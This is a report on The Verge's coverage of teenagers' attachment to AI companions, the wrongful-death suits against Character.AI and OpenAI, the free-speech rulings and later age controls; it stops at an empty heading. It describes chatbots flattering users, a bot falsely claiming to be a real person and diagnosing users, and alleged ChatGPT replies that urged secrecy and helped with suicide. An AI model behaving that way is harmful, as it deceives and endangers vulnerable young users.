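# The Verge's reporting on chatbot harms to teenagers and the lawsuits over AI companions

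## What The Verge reported about teenagers and AI companions

The Verge is a US technology news site. Since 2024 its reporters have written about teenagers who grow attached to chatbots, families who blame a chatbot for a child's death or injury, and how companies and lawmakers have responded. Most of the stories are about Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented or borrowed characters, or OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

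The Verge's earliest long piece on the subject, *The teens making friends with AI chatbots* (Lucas, 2024), is original reporting based on interviews with teenagers and a test of a chatbot. *Character.AI and Google sued after chatbot-obsessed teen's death* (Emma Roth, 2024) and *Character.AI sued again over 'harmful' messages sent to teens* (Adi Robertson, 2024) cover the first lawsuits. Both articles summarize court filings, so the claims in them are the families' allegations. Hayden Field, the site's senior AI reporter, and Alex Heath, its deputy editor in 2025, covered ChatGPT on *Decoder*, The Verge's interview podcast. Some of those episodes discuss findings that newspapers reported first.

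Vox Media owned The Verge throughout 2024 and 2025. Penske Media, the publisher of *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, bought it in June 2026 (Roush, 2026, *The Verge is sold to Penske Media*). It now belongs to a new Penske subsidiary, PMX, according to TheWrap's *Penske Acquires Remaining Vox Media Brands One Month After Murdoch*. Vox Media's shareholders kept a minority stake in PMX.

Vox Media also had a commercial tie to OpenAI. In May 2024 it signed a multi-year agreement that lets OpenAI train models on its archives, including The Verge's, as reported in Axios' *The Atlantic, Vox Media ink licensing, product deals with OpenAI* (2024). The Verge disclosed in *Vox Media and The Atlantic sign content deals with OpenAI* that Vox Media was its parent company and that the terms were secret. Later, Heath's introduction to an August 2025 interview with the head of ChatGPT did not mention the agreement,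 and neither did the published notes to Field's September 2025 episode on ChatGPT and mental health. Two episodes are too few to establish a policy, and Field's was critical of OpenAI. TheWrap's account of the sale does not mention the agreement either, so it is unclear whether the agreement still covers The Verge.

### What counts as an AI companion

An AI companion is a chatbot built or used for an ongoing personal relationship, such as friendship or romance. A general-purpose chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, is offered for many tasks. The two overlap because people can use a general-purpose chatbot as a companion.

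Torney (2025), in testimony to the US Senate, gave the non-profit Common Sense Media's definition of an AI companion, which includes ChatGPT when people use it for emotional or mental health support. A teenager who told ChatGPT about every quarrel at home, night after night for months, would therefore be using it as a companion, even though OpenAI offers it for writing, coding and looking things up.

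Using a companion app for something other than companionship is harder to classify. Suppose a teenager asks a Character.AI version of Albert Einstein to explain a physics problem. Under Torney's definition, Character.AI is a dedicated companion app regardless of how anyone uses it. But according to a presentation by Michael Robb, Common Sense Media told the teenagers it surveyed that the survey was not about "AI tools like homework helpers". A teenager could reasonably leave the physics session out of the answer. The session is probably best described as a non-companion use of a companion product. A survey of companion uses will therefore give a different total from a count of the product's users.

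### How attachment forms

A language model is a program that predicts which words are likely to come next in a text. To make it play a character, a service puts a description of the character at the start of the conversation, and the model continues the text in a way that fits. The service adds each new message to the text, and the next reply depends on all of it, up to a length limit.

Psychologist, a user-made character, was one of the most popular on Character.AI in 2024. Lucas reported that its description was "Someone who helps with life difficulties" and that its fixed greeting asks what brings the visitor here today. The character can sound like a therapist without clinical training because the model learned from a great deal of text in which therapists talk. In The Verge's test, the bot also insisted that it was "definitely a real person", probably because the psychologists in the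 books and transcripts it learned from are people and would say so.

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user, also makes chatbots more appealing. It comes partly from training, which makes a model give more of the kinds of answers people rate highly, and people like to hear that they are right. Kashmir Hill, a *New York Times* reporter, gave this explanation in The Verge's *How chatbots — and their makers — are enabling AI psychosis* (2025), the *Decoder* episode that Field hosted. She described a feedback loop in which a user who writes about dark thoughts gets replies that move in the same direction, and those replies shape the next message.

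Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* that companions differ from games and social media because they can recall earlier conversations, adapt to the user's mood and simulate intimacy. They cite research in which people felt valued when a chatbot followed up on a health complaint from an earlier chat. A companion is also available at any hour and can keep generating replies, so the conversation has no natural end. Psychologists have long used the term "parasocial relationship" for a one-sided bond with a celebrity or a fictional character. A bond with a chatbot is also one-sided, but that is much easier to forget because the chatbot replies.

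### The teenagers Lucas interviewed

Lucas's feature appeared on 4 May 2024, more than five months before the Setzer family sued Character.AI. It quotes four users, identified by aliases: Aaron, 15, from Alberta; Frankie, 15, from California; Hawk, 17, from Idaho; and Elias, 15, from New Mexico.

The teenagers mostly described ways the bots had helped them. Aaron had fallen out with a group of friends, cried every night, and turned to Psychologist, a bot that would respond at any hour. It told Aaron to respect the friends' decision, and Aaron credited it with making recovery possible. Frankie used bots "like free therapy" to avoid burdening friends. Elias played an anthropomorphic golden retriever who explores cities and mountains. Aaron and Hawk thought practice with the bots had made them better at talking to people.

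They also had worries. Aaron admitted to being perhaps "a little addicted". Hawk found it more comfortable to sit alone with the lights off than to go out, and warned that careless users might end up talking to computers more than to people. On Reddit, Lucas found users who said they spent 12 hours a day on the service. The feature reported an average of two hours a day, but the company later disclosed a figure of about 75 minutes.

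The strongest evidence in the piece is The Verge's own test, because it does not depend on anyone's memory. The Psychologist bot claimed to infer mental health problems from one-line messages. It suggested depression and bipolar disorder, and at one point raised the possibility of childhood abuse. The bot had received more than 95 million messages by then. Character.AI did not answer Lucas's requests for comment.

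Kelly Merrill Jr., who studies communication technology at the University of Cincinnati, said that research on mental health chatbots was largely positive, though many of the products were new and got a lot wrong. The concern was that a teenager used to an agreeable bot would have a bad time with real people, go back to the bot, and then find people even harder. Merrill also compared the bots to the anonymous chat rooms of 20 years earlier, which were risky but generally fine for cautious users. Lucas made a similar point about fan fiction, whose teenage writers mostly turned out well. The fan fiction comparison is fair for role play but works less well for the Psychologist bot, which offers users diagnoses.

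### Larger samples

Four teenagers are too few to show what is typical. Namvarpour and colleagues studied posts from 291 Reddit accounts, though the way they chose them limits the conclusions. They searched Character.AI's main Reddit forum for posts from January 2023 to April 2025 that contained words such as "addict", "obsess", "attach" and "unhealthy", and had 5,535 after removing duplicates and deleted posts. They then used a language model to pick out posts whose writers appeared to be 13 to 17 and checked its selection by hand, which left 318 posts.

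The team sorted the posts by the six signs in a standard model of behavioural addiction: the activity dominates a person's life, changes their mood, takes more and more time, causes distress when it stops, conflicts with other things, and draws them back after they quit. Conflict was the most common. In 60 posts (19%) teenagers were frustrated with their own use, and in 40 (13%) they put Character.AI ahead of everything else. In another 43 (14%) they described a strong attachment to a bot. Teenagers said they started using it to cope with distress in 39 posts and for entertainment in only 8.

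These figures should not be read as rates among teenagers, because a search for "addict" finds people who think they are addicted, and contented users like Elias have little reason to write such a post. The researchers acknowledge that their data may overrepresent people who had recognised a problem and chose to share it. They could not verify anyone's age, they studied one service in one language, and they concede that the addiction model may oversimplify what the teenagers felt. The study can show how overreliance develops when it does occur, and its findings on this are consistent with Lucas's account. Teenagers often arrived lonely or upset, found relief, and then struggled to stop. Some left when life offline improved, and 18 posts mentioned new friends, partners or other activities. Aaron had also changed schools and made a new friend. He preferred "talking with people in real life",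 but still praised Character.AI and recommended it to other teenagers.

Surveys are the better guide to how common AI companions are. Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 US teenagers aged 13 to 17. According to Briefly's *Who Is Your Teen Talking To?*, 72% had used an AI companion and 52% were regular users, though "regular" meant only a few times a month or more. The Reporter for Kids' *Teens are increasingly turning to AI companions* gives a more telling figure: one in five spent at least as much time with a companion as with real friends.

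A Pew Research Center survey from autumn 2025, cited in the *Supplementary Report* (2026) by JCOTS, Virginia's legislative technology commission, found that 64% of US teenagers use chatbots of any kind. This is lower than the 72% who told Common Sense Media they had used a companion, most likely because of the wording. Common Sense Media asked about having used a companion, and its definition included chatting with an AI about one's day, which a teenager can do with almost any chatbot. The 72% is therefore best read as the share who have tried such conversations, not as a measure of attachment.

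The Reddit posts and Lucas's interviews also predate November 2025, when Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors. Teenagers can still use other chatbots. In August 2026, ABC News' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (2026) reported that they were using ChatGPT for schoolwork, everyday questions and "even companionship".

### Attachment to ChatGPT

When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested, some in the language of grief, and the company soon brought the old model back. In *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Heath he was surprised by how strongly people felt about a particular model. Turley called users' friendships with the chatbot a "side effect" and said that OpenAI had no particular incentive to maximise the time people spend using it, because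 the company makes its money from subscriptions.

Hill was sceptical a month later on *Decoder*. Some of the people in Hill's stories used ChatGPT for eight hours a day, and Hill argued that a company that was really looking would have noticed. Turley's point about incentives is also weaker than it sounds. A subscription business needs people to keep paying, even if it does not need long sessions, and someone who regards the product as a best friend is unlikely to cancel.

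Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told The Verge that "way under 1 percent" of users had unhealthy relationships with ChatGPT. He said this at a dinner that same August, which Heath described in *I talked to Sam Altman about the GPT-5 launch fiasco*. Platformer counted ten reporters at the table. One percent of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users would be 7 million people. Rani Molla of Sherwood News pointed out that even half a percent would be 3.5 million, and one user in a thousand would still be 700,000.

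In the remark, Altman did not explain what he counted as unhealthy or how OpenAI measured it. He was also describing users of all ages, so the remark cannot be used to calculate a rate for teenagers. In a fuller quotation that Barchart published, he went on to describe a much larger group of hundreds of millions of people who had no such bond but had got used to ChatGPT's validation and support.

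Hill reported on severe cases. In March 2025 Hill began to receive emails from strangers who believed they had made a grand discovery with ChatGPT, which had then told them to contact a reporter. Hill interviewed them. Some believed that they lived in a simulation, others that they were mathematical geniuses or could talk to spirits. In Hill's account, the chatbot had started role-playing without the user realising it. One expert compared it to a "sycophantic improv actor" that accepts whatever scene the user sets up. Several of these people had no history of mental illness that Hill knew of. The cases show that such episodes happen, but people who email a newspaper are even more self-selected than people who post on Reddit. Field said on the programme that a reporter's inbox is anecdotal evidence.

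The episode's title uses the phrase "AI psychosis", a journalist's label that appears in neither of the standard manuals of psychiatric diagnosis, the American DSM and the World Health Organization's ICD. Psychosis itself is a group of symptoms, chiefly delusions, hallucinations and disordered thinking, that can occur in schizophrenia, mania or severe depression, or after drug use. "AI psychosis" has no diagnostic criteria for which symptoms must be present, for how long, or what else a doctor must rule out. It refers to a suspected trigger and groups together people whom a psychiatrist might treat quite differently. Hill spoke of both psychotic breakdowns and manic episodes, and one man in the reporting already had a diagnosis of schizophrenia.

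The label also fits poorly with the case that brought Hill's work the most attention. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Field asked Hill to distinguish people with delusions from depressed people who confide in a chatbot, and Hill placed Raine in the second group. Raine's father found the conversations only after his son's death, and concluded that ChatGPT had become Adam's best friend without anyone in the family knowing.

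## The lawsuits over speech, product design and cause

The best-known lawsuits in The Verge's coverage concern two boys. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after using Character.AI for ten months. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI, had confided in ChatGPT before his death. Both families sued for wrongful death, claiming that the defendants were at fault for the boys' deaths. They also rely on product liability, which makes a maker legally responsible for harm caused by a defective design or a missing warning.

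### Garcia's complaint

Megan Garcia, Setzer's mother, sued Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google in October 2024. Roth reported that she sued for wrongful death, negligence, deceptive trade practices and product liability, and that her central charge was that the service was "unreasonably dangerous" and lacked guardrails, yet the company marketed it to children. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against Character.AI Over Teen's Suicide* (Miller and Lennett, 2024) goes through the suit claim by claim and agrees with Roth's account.

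Roth left out the sexual content, which is a large part of the case. Garcia alleged that characters had sexual conversations with her son, and one of her claims rests on a Florida law against simulating sexual activity online for a viewer under 16. Roth also wrote that Google "acquired the Character.AI leadership team". In Garcia's fuller account, Google made a $2.7 billion deal for a non-exclusive licence to the company's language model and rehired the founders. Google did not buy the company, and this mattered later because Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app.

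Garcia alleged that Setzer became addicted within a couple of months of downloading the app in April 2023. He withdrew to his bedroom and quit the basketball team. A therapist who did not know about Character.AI diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. Five days after his parents took away his phone, he found it and told a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones* that he could come home right now. The reply encouraged him to. Neither message mentions suicide, so their meaning depends on earlier conversations. According to Garcia, the character had previously asked him whether he had a plan.

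Garcia also proposed safer designs: a paid subscription to keep children out, warnings, a way to report harm, parental controls, and characters with fewer human traits. Proposals like these help a product-liability case because a court can compare them with the actual design.

In December 2024, Robertson reported in The Verge on a second suit, filed in Texas. The family of a 17-year-old alleged that Character.AI had led the teenager to self-harm, and made similar claims of negligence and defective design against the company and Google. The teenager survived, so this was not a wrongful-death suit.

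### The free speech defence

In January 2025, Character.AI asked the Florida court to dismiss Garcia's case, relying mainly on the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. The amendment restrains the government, but a court's award of damages counts as government action, so publishers and broadcasters often invoke it in private suits.

The defence rests on three premises: a chatbot's output is expression, users have a right to receive expression whatever its source, and liability for the output would violate that right. If all three hold, Garcia's claims fail however strong her evidence is.

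To argue that output is expression, the company compared its characters to computer-controlled characters in video games and to people on social media, since the First Amendment protects both games and social media. To support the right to receive that expression, it quoted Justice Antonin Scalia's remark that the amendment "is written in terms of 'speech,' not speakers", as Bomboy reported in *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* (2025). It also cited cases in which listeners had rights even though the speaker's rights were unclear. A long line of precedent supported the last premise, as courts have repeatedly thrown out claims that media companies' speech caused harm, including suicides by minors. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, stresses this point.

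Garcia's lawyers replied that speech needs a person who means something by it, and a language model has no intentions. In a brief quoted in Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*, they called its outputs "probabilistic computations". They argued that a listener's right derives from a human speaker's, and that nobody in the case claimed the words as their own. They also cited a 1980s appeals ruling that Blackie the Talking Cat, whose owners collected money from passers-by, was not a person with a right to free speech. Character.AI answered that the ruling discussed the cat's rights in three sentences of a humorous footnote and did not address listeners' rights.

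Three youth organisations supported Garcia in an amicus brief. Grigic, a student attorney who helped draft it, summarised it in *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in First U.S. Case*. The organisations compared free speech with copyright, which does not cover work that no human created. They also argued that the judge should not rule on how these systems produce text before anyone had gathered evidence on it.

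### What Judge Conway decided

Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed in May 2025. The Verge's headline, *Are Character AI's chatbots protected speech? One court isn't sure*, describes the ruling accurately. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output is speech, and the heading above that passage includes the words "at this stage". Courthouse News went further than she did, reporting that she had found that language models are not speech.

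The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) also gave Character.AI a partial win that The Verge did not mention. Conway held that the company could assert its users' First Amendment rights, comparing it to a beer vendor that the Supreme Court had allowed to argue for the rights of young male customers.

The company lost on whether the output is expression. Conway wrote that it had compared the output to video games without explaining how the two are alike. Games are protected because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot. She also cited a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that if a platform's owners write an algorithm to remove posts that support a certain position, the algorithm carries out their choice. If they ask a language model to remove "hateful" posts and the model determines what is hateful, it is less clear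 that a human has made an expressive choice. Character.AI's output seemed to Conway more like the second case, so she did not need to decide whether free speech would defeat the claims if the output is later found to be speech.

The two sides also disputed whether Character.AI is a product. Courts rarely treat words or ideas as products, and Ryan Calo, a law professor, had told Miller and Lennett that this would make the suit hard to win. Conway allowed the product claims only where they arise from defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks and reporting tools, and not from ideas or expressions within it. She relied partly on a Florida case in which the Lyft app had allegedly distracted a driver, and the complaint concerned the app itself rather than any message in it.

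A missing age check is easy to separate from what a character says, but human mannerisms are harder to separate. Garcia objected to characters that write "uhm" and insist they are real people, which are design choices but also words. According to the National Law Review, developers may raise the related objection that nobody can trace a given output to a specific piece of programming, as the usual analysis of a design defect requires.

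Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress because Florida law typically requires offensive physical contact and the alleged conduct was directed at Setzer, not his mother. She kept Google in the case over allegations that it made a component of the app and aided Character.AI. A Google spokesperson told Law360 that the companies were "entirely separate" and that Google had not designed the app or any component of it (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*).

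Two of the surviving claims were weaker than they appear in The Verge's article. The Verge quoted Garcia's allegation that users were misled into thinking some characters were licensed mental health professionals. Conway noted that Garcia never specifically alleged that Setzer believed this. The claim survived because Garcia alleged that he thought the characters were real. The claim about sexual conversations went ahead after both sides offered only "conclusory statements" on whether the Florida law covered the chats.

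On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim, so the ruling did not decide whether Character.AI was at fault. Garcia would still have had to prove that the app was defective and that the defect caused her son's death. Character.AI could have disputed every fact and raised the speech defence again with supporting evidence.

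### The objections to the ruling

In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, asked Conway to permit an early appeal. A defendant who loses a motion to dismiss in federal court has no automatic right to appeal immediately, as FIRE explains on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*

FIRE argues that people express themselves through a chatbot's output, not that chatbots themselves have rights. Developers do so when they decide how to train and tune a model, and users do so when they steer it with their prompts. If the output is not speech, FIRE warned, the government could control what AI systems tell people without any constitutional limit, and plaintiffs could use lawsuits to suppress ideas they dislike. It also feared that later courts would follow the first ruling, citing a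 1997 case against America Online whose reading of Section 230 was adopted by hundreds of later courts.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticized the ruling, which its subtitle says "Misses the Mark". Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology told The Verge that the First Amendment analysis was "pretty thin", though she acknowledged that the decision was preliminary and the questions new.

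FIRE's worry about a general rule that AI output is never speech is reasonable, because under such a rule the First Amendment would not stop a law that forbade chatbots to criticise the president. But Conway did not adopt that rule. Treating the output as speech would not necessarily have ended Garcia's case either, because some speech, such as defamation, can lead to liability, and a demand for age checks has little to do with what a character may say.

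### OpenAI's defence in the Raine case

OpenAI answered the Raines' suit in a San Francisco court in November 2025, and Lawler covered the answer for The Verge in *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT*. He relied largely on NBC News and Bloomberg for the contents of the filing.

OpenAI blamed Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". Its terms bar minors from using the service without a parent's consent, and bar anyone from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. The family argues that a teenager's use was foreseeable. Raine's father told a Senate panel that ChatGPT had begun as a "homework helper", and lawyers for other plaintiffs say that OpenAI distributes it in American schools. Product liability generally covers misuse that a maker could reasonably foresee, and this misuse seems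 foreseeable because OpenAI had written a rule against it. Terms of use also offer little protection against a minor, who can often cancel a contract. Garcia disaffirmed any contract her son had made with Character.AI.

OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times. His family alleges that it gave him information about suicide methods, urged him to keep his thoughts from them and offered to draft a suicide note. Both accounts can be true, but a referral helps less if the next reply contradicts it. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

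Lawler did not mention OpenAI's argument about Raine's earlier history. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claim that Raine told the chatbot he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. This is probably OpenAI's strongest factual argument. It makes it harder to show that he would have lived without ChatGPT, but it does not settle the matter, because the law does not usually require a defendant's conduct to be the only cause of a death.

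Raine's family blames his death on "deliberate design choices" in GPT-4o, the model he used. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their claim that OpenAI can block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm. If that is right, OpenAI could have made the model safer. Lawyers for other plaintiffs set out a wider theory in a memorandum attached to the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). They argue that several features together foster dependency: a memory full of intimate details, human-like empathy, sycophancy, pressure to keep talking and availability at any hour.

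OpenAI's remaining defence is Section 230, the US law that shields online services from liability for content supplied by others. Social networks can use it because their users write the posts. ChatGPT writes its own replies, even if a user's messages shape them, so OpenAI has to show that those replies count as someone else's content. Calo thought in 2024 that Character.AI could not "hide behind Section 230". Conway's ruling does not address the law.

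The defence is also hard to reconcile with FIRE's theory of speech. The more a chatbot's output expresses its developer's choices, the stronger the developer's claim to free speech, but the harder it is to argue that others supplied the content. A company could try to base both arguments on the user's contribution, but that would be awkward when the family objects to what the chatbot wrote back.

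### Why the whole chat record matters

OpenAI complained that the family had quoted parts of Raine's chats that "require more context", and gave the court more of the chats under seal. It says a "full reading" shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death, but outsiders cannot check this because the sealed chats are not public.

The 100 referrals were spread over months of conversation, and without the total number of messages about suicide, there is no way to tell whether ChatGPT referred Raine to help nearly every time or only occasionally. If the referrals were concentrated in the early weeks, that would suggest the safeguards later failed, while referrals that continued to the end would help OpenAI. The conversations could also show whether Raine's suicidal thoughts grew worse as he used the chatbot, and whether he acted on anything it told him.

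To judge what Raine would have done without ChatGPT, a jury would need evidence from the rest of his life, such as medical records and accounts from people who knew him, even if it had a complete record of his chats. The same was true of Setzer, whose last exchange with a character is ambiguous on its own.

### Settlements, bankruptcy and new suits

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have found a chatbot company liable for a user's suicide or self-harm. Character.AI and Google settled with Garcia and other families in January 2026, which ended the cases without a decision on who was at fault and left Conway's questions about speech and products unanswered.

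Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Chapter 11 of the US bankruptcy code lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its debts. A filing normally halts lawsuits against the company, and people with unsettled claims must seek payment alongside its other creditors.

The company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid of over $32 million. Disney is to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for some of its legal claims. The two bids total about a fiftieth of the value of Google's 2024 deal. The court had scheduled a hearing on the sales for 7 and 8 December.

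Smirks and Pangs was formed only on 13 November. Dupré reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026) that a judge made Character.AI reveal the firm's backer, the New York investment company Octave Advisors. State attorneys general objected to the sale of users' chats. Character.AI says adults' chats will move with the platform but the accounts and data of under-18s will not. The company did not explain in its announcement what would happen to the minors' records, which could be evidence in future lawsuits by families.

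Raine is still some way from trial. In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court grouped it with 11 other cases against OpenAI so that one judge could manage them all. OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases, but Murphy left one out because the court had no evidence of proper notice. He paused all of them, including any further challenges to the complaints, until a coordinating judge took over. No court appears to have ruled since then on OpenAI's main defences in Raine.

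Most of the people in these cases were adults. The plaintiffs' memorandum covered eight of the 12 cases, and only two of those involved minors, Raine and 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey. Five of the eight were wrongful-death suits, according to *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. In a separate federal suit over a murder-suicide, a judge refused in April 2026 to pause the case for the state proceedings, Courthouse News reported. The ruling concerned which court should hear the dispute and did not address fault.

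More suits followed in the autumn. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that in October the parents of a woman with epilepsy alleged that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for her to come off the medication keeping her alive. In Florida, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over a mass shooting at a university, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

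Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents several of the families, announced three more suits against OpenAI on 16 October and expected them to join the San Francisco cases. In two of them, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT brought on psychosis, and their lawyers say they are still recovering. The third concerns Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15. His family alleges that over three months ChatGPT drew him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. Their lawyers say that he had no history of mental health problems and that police found no family or emotional cause for his death. If the evidence supports this, OpenAI will not be able to cite earlier risk factors as it did with Raine, and the dispute over cause will depend even more on the chats.

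## Safety features and age controls

Character.AI and OpenAI have added many safeguards for minors since late 2024, most of them after families sued. Each kind addresses a different failure.

| Control | How it works | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis message | The service detects talk of suicide or self-harm and shows a hotline or another source of help | A user in danger hears only from the chatbot |
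| Separate model for teenagers | Minors get a model, or a set of rules, with tighter limits on sexual and other content | The chatbot talks to a 14-year-old as it would to an adult |
| Time limit | A reminder or a cut-off comes after a set period | Conversations have no natural end |
| Parental controls | Settings let a parent limit a teenager's use or see information about it | Parents do not know that anything is wrong |
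| Age prediction | The service estimates from behaviour and account data whether a user is a minor | Minors give a false age |
| Age verification | The user shows evidence of age, such as an identity document | Predictions and stated ages can be wrong |
| Removal of open-ended chat | Minors lose free conversation that has no fixed task or end | Teenagers can grow attached even to a chatbot that says nothing harmful |

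Age assurance covers all methods of establishing a user's age, including prediction and verification. Teen models and chat bans for minors depend on accurate age assurance, because neither protects a 13-year-old whose account lists their age as 19.

### Character.AI's teen model

In December 2024, when Character.AI faced two lawsuits over harm to minors, The Verge's *Character.AI has retrained its chatbots to stop chatting up teens* reported that the company had built separate models for adults and teenagers. The teenagers' model had tighter limits, especially on romance, and the company also tried to detect prompts meant to draw out sexual replies. Minors could no longer edit a character's replies, a feature that had let users add content the filter might have blocked. A pop-up now directed anyone who mentioned suicide or self-harm to a national hotline.

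Character.AI also promised a notice after an hour of continuous chat. It said parental controls, due in early 2025, would tell parents how long their child spent on the service and which characters the child talked to most. The parental tool, Parental Insights, sends a summary but not a full log of the chats.

The Verge's reporter also visited a character named "Therapist", whose tagline still described it as a licensed therapist. The company had left this false claim in place and added a yellow box beside it warning that the character was neither a real person nor a licensed professional. Such a warning helps a user who reads it at the start, but it is easy to forget an hour later if the character insists that it is human, as the Psychologist bot did in Lucas's test.

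All the measures for teenagers relied on the age users gave when they signed up, so a 14-year-old who claimed to be an adult got the adult model.

### The ban on open-ended chat

In late October 2025, Character.AI immediately limited minors to two hours of open-ended chat a day and said it would ban them from it entirely by 25 November, according to The Verge's *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*. Teenagers could still reread old chats, create characters and make videos and stories. Chief executive Karandeep Anand told The Verge that users spent a "much smaller percentage" of their time on those features. The company said it was "deeply sorry" to remove a feature that most teenagers used within its rules.

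To enforce the ban, Character.AI built an age model that classifies users partly by the types of characters they choose and partly by other data from the site or third parties. It planned to run the model on new and existing accounts. Adults whom the model flags as minors can prove their age to Persona, an outside company, for instance with a government ID. Choice of characters is a reasonable but rough clue to age, because an adult who likes the same cartoon as young teenagers will pick many of the same characters.

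Anand told The Verge that fewer than 10% of users reported being under 18, and that the company could not know the real figure until it ran the model. The reported share includes only minors who told the truth about their age. It had fallen during 2025 as the company added restrictions, and Anand said that those users had gone to "other platforms, which are not as safe".

That claim is plausible, since many other chatbots were open to teenagers, but The Verge's article gives no data for it. The count would also have fallen if teenagers had returned by claiming to be adults. Character.AI did not let users change their age or open a second account with a different age, though a teenager could probably get around this with a new email address. Anand also had an interest in describing competitors as worse. If Anand was right, the ban moved some of the risk to other services rather than removing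 it.

Asked whether someone could always get around an age check, Anand said "the answer is always yes". He said the company was aiming for better accuracy, not perfect accuracy.

### OpenAI's safeguards in long conversations

ChatGPT already had crisis messages when the Raines sued OpenAI in August 2025. OpenAI said that month in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it had trained its models since early 2023 not to give instructions for self-harm. In the US, ChatGPT referred people who expressed suicidal intent to the 988 hotline. Classifiers, separate programs that categorize text, blocked replies that broke the rules.

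OpenAI admitted in the same post that these safeguards can weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might give the hotline when someone first mentions suicide, then many messages later give an answer that the rules forbid. The company said only that parts of the safety training "may degrade" as the exchange grows. A likely reason is that the growing text of the conversation dilutes the training's influence on ChatGPT's answers. People who use ChatGPT as a companion are especially likely to have conversations this long.

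OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes a partial remedy. A specially trained model writes short notes, called safety summaries, about earlier signs of danger. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT can draw on them in later chats. In the company's own tests, safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% when the signs were spread over several conversations. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

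### Parental controls and age prediction

On 16 September 2025, OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* described the parental controls the company would release that month. Parents could link their account to a teenager's by email, turn off memory and chat history, block ChatGPT at certain hours, and get an alert if the system detected acute distress. OpenAI announced the controls' release at the end of the month. In *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*, Vaishnavi J (2025) counted that announcement as the company's third post about teenagers in two weeks.

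Field reported in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT will stop talking about suicide with teens* that Altman published his own post on the same day, hours before a Senate hearing on chatbots. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) conceded that the three principles in his title conflict, and he put safety first for teenagers. OpenAI would estimate users' ages from how they used ChatGPT, treat doubtful cases as minors, and ask for ID in some places. ChatGPT would not flirt with teenagers or discuss suicide with them, even for a story. If a minor had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to reach the parents. If it could not reach them and harm was imminent, it would contact the authorities. For minors, this reversed the policy OpenAI had stated three weeks earlier, which was not to refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

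OpenAI began rolling out the age model to users on 20 January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses the account's age, the times of day it is active, patterns of use and the user's stated age. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics users discuss. For accounts that the model flags, ChatGPT reduces graphic violence, sexual or romantic role play and diet content, among other things.

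An adult wrongly flagged as a minor can verify their age through Persona, which Character.AI also chose. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. OpenAI says that Persona deletes these within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age estimate. Age predictions can also change, so an adult may be moved to the teen version after months of ordinary use. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* (2026) reported that this was happening, and that many of those affected minded giving more personal details to correct the system's mistake.

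### Why age models flag so many adults

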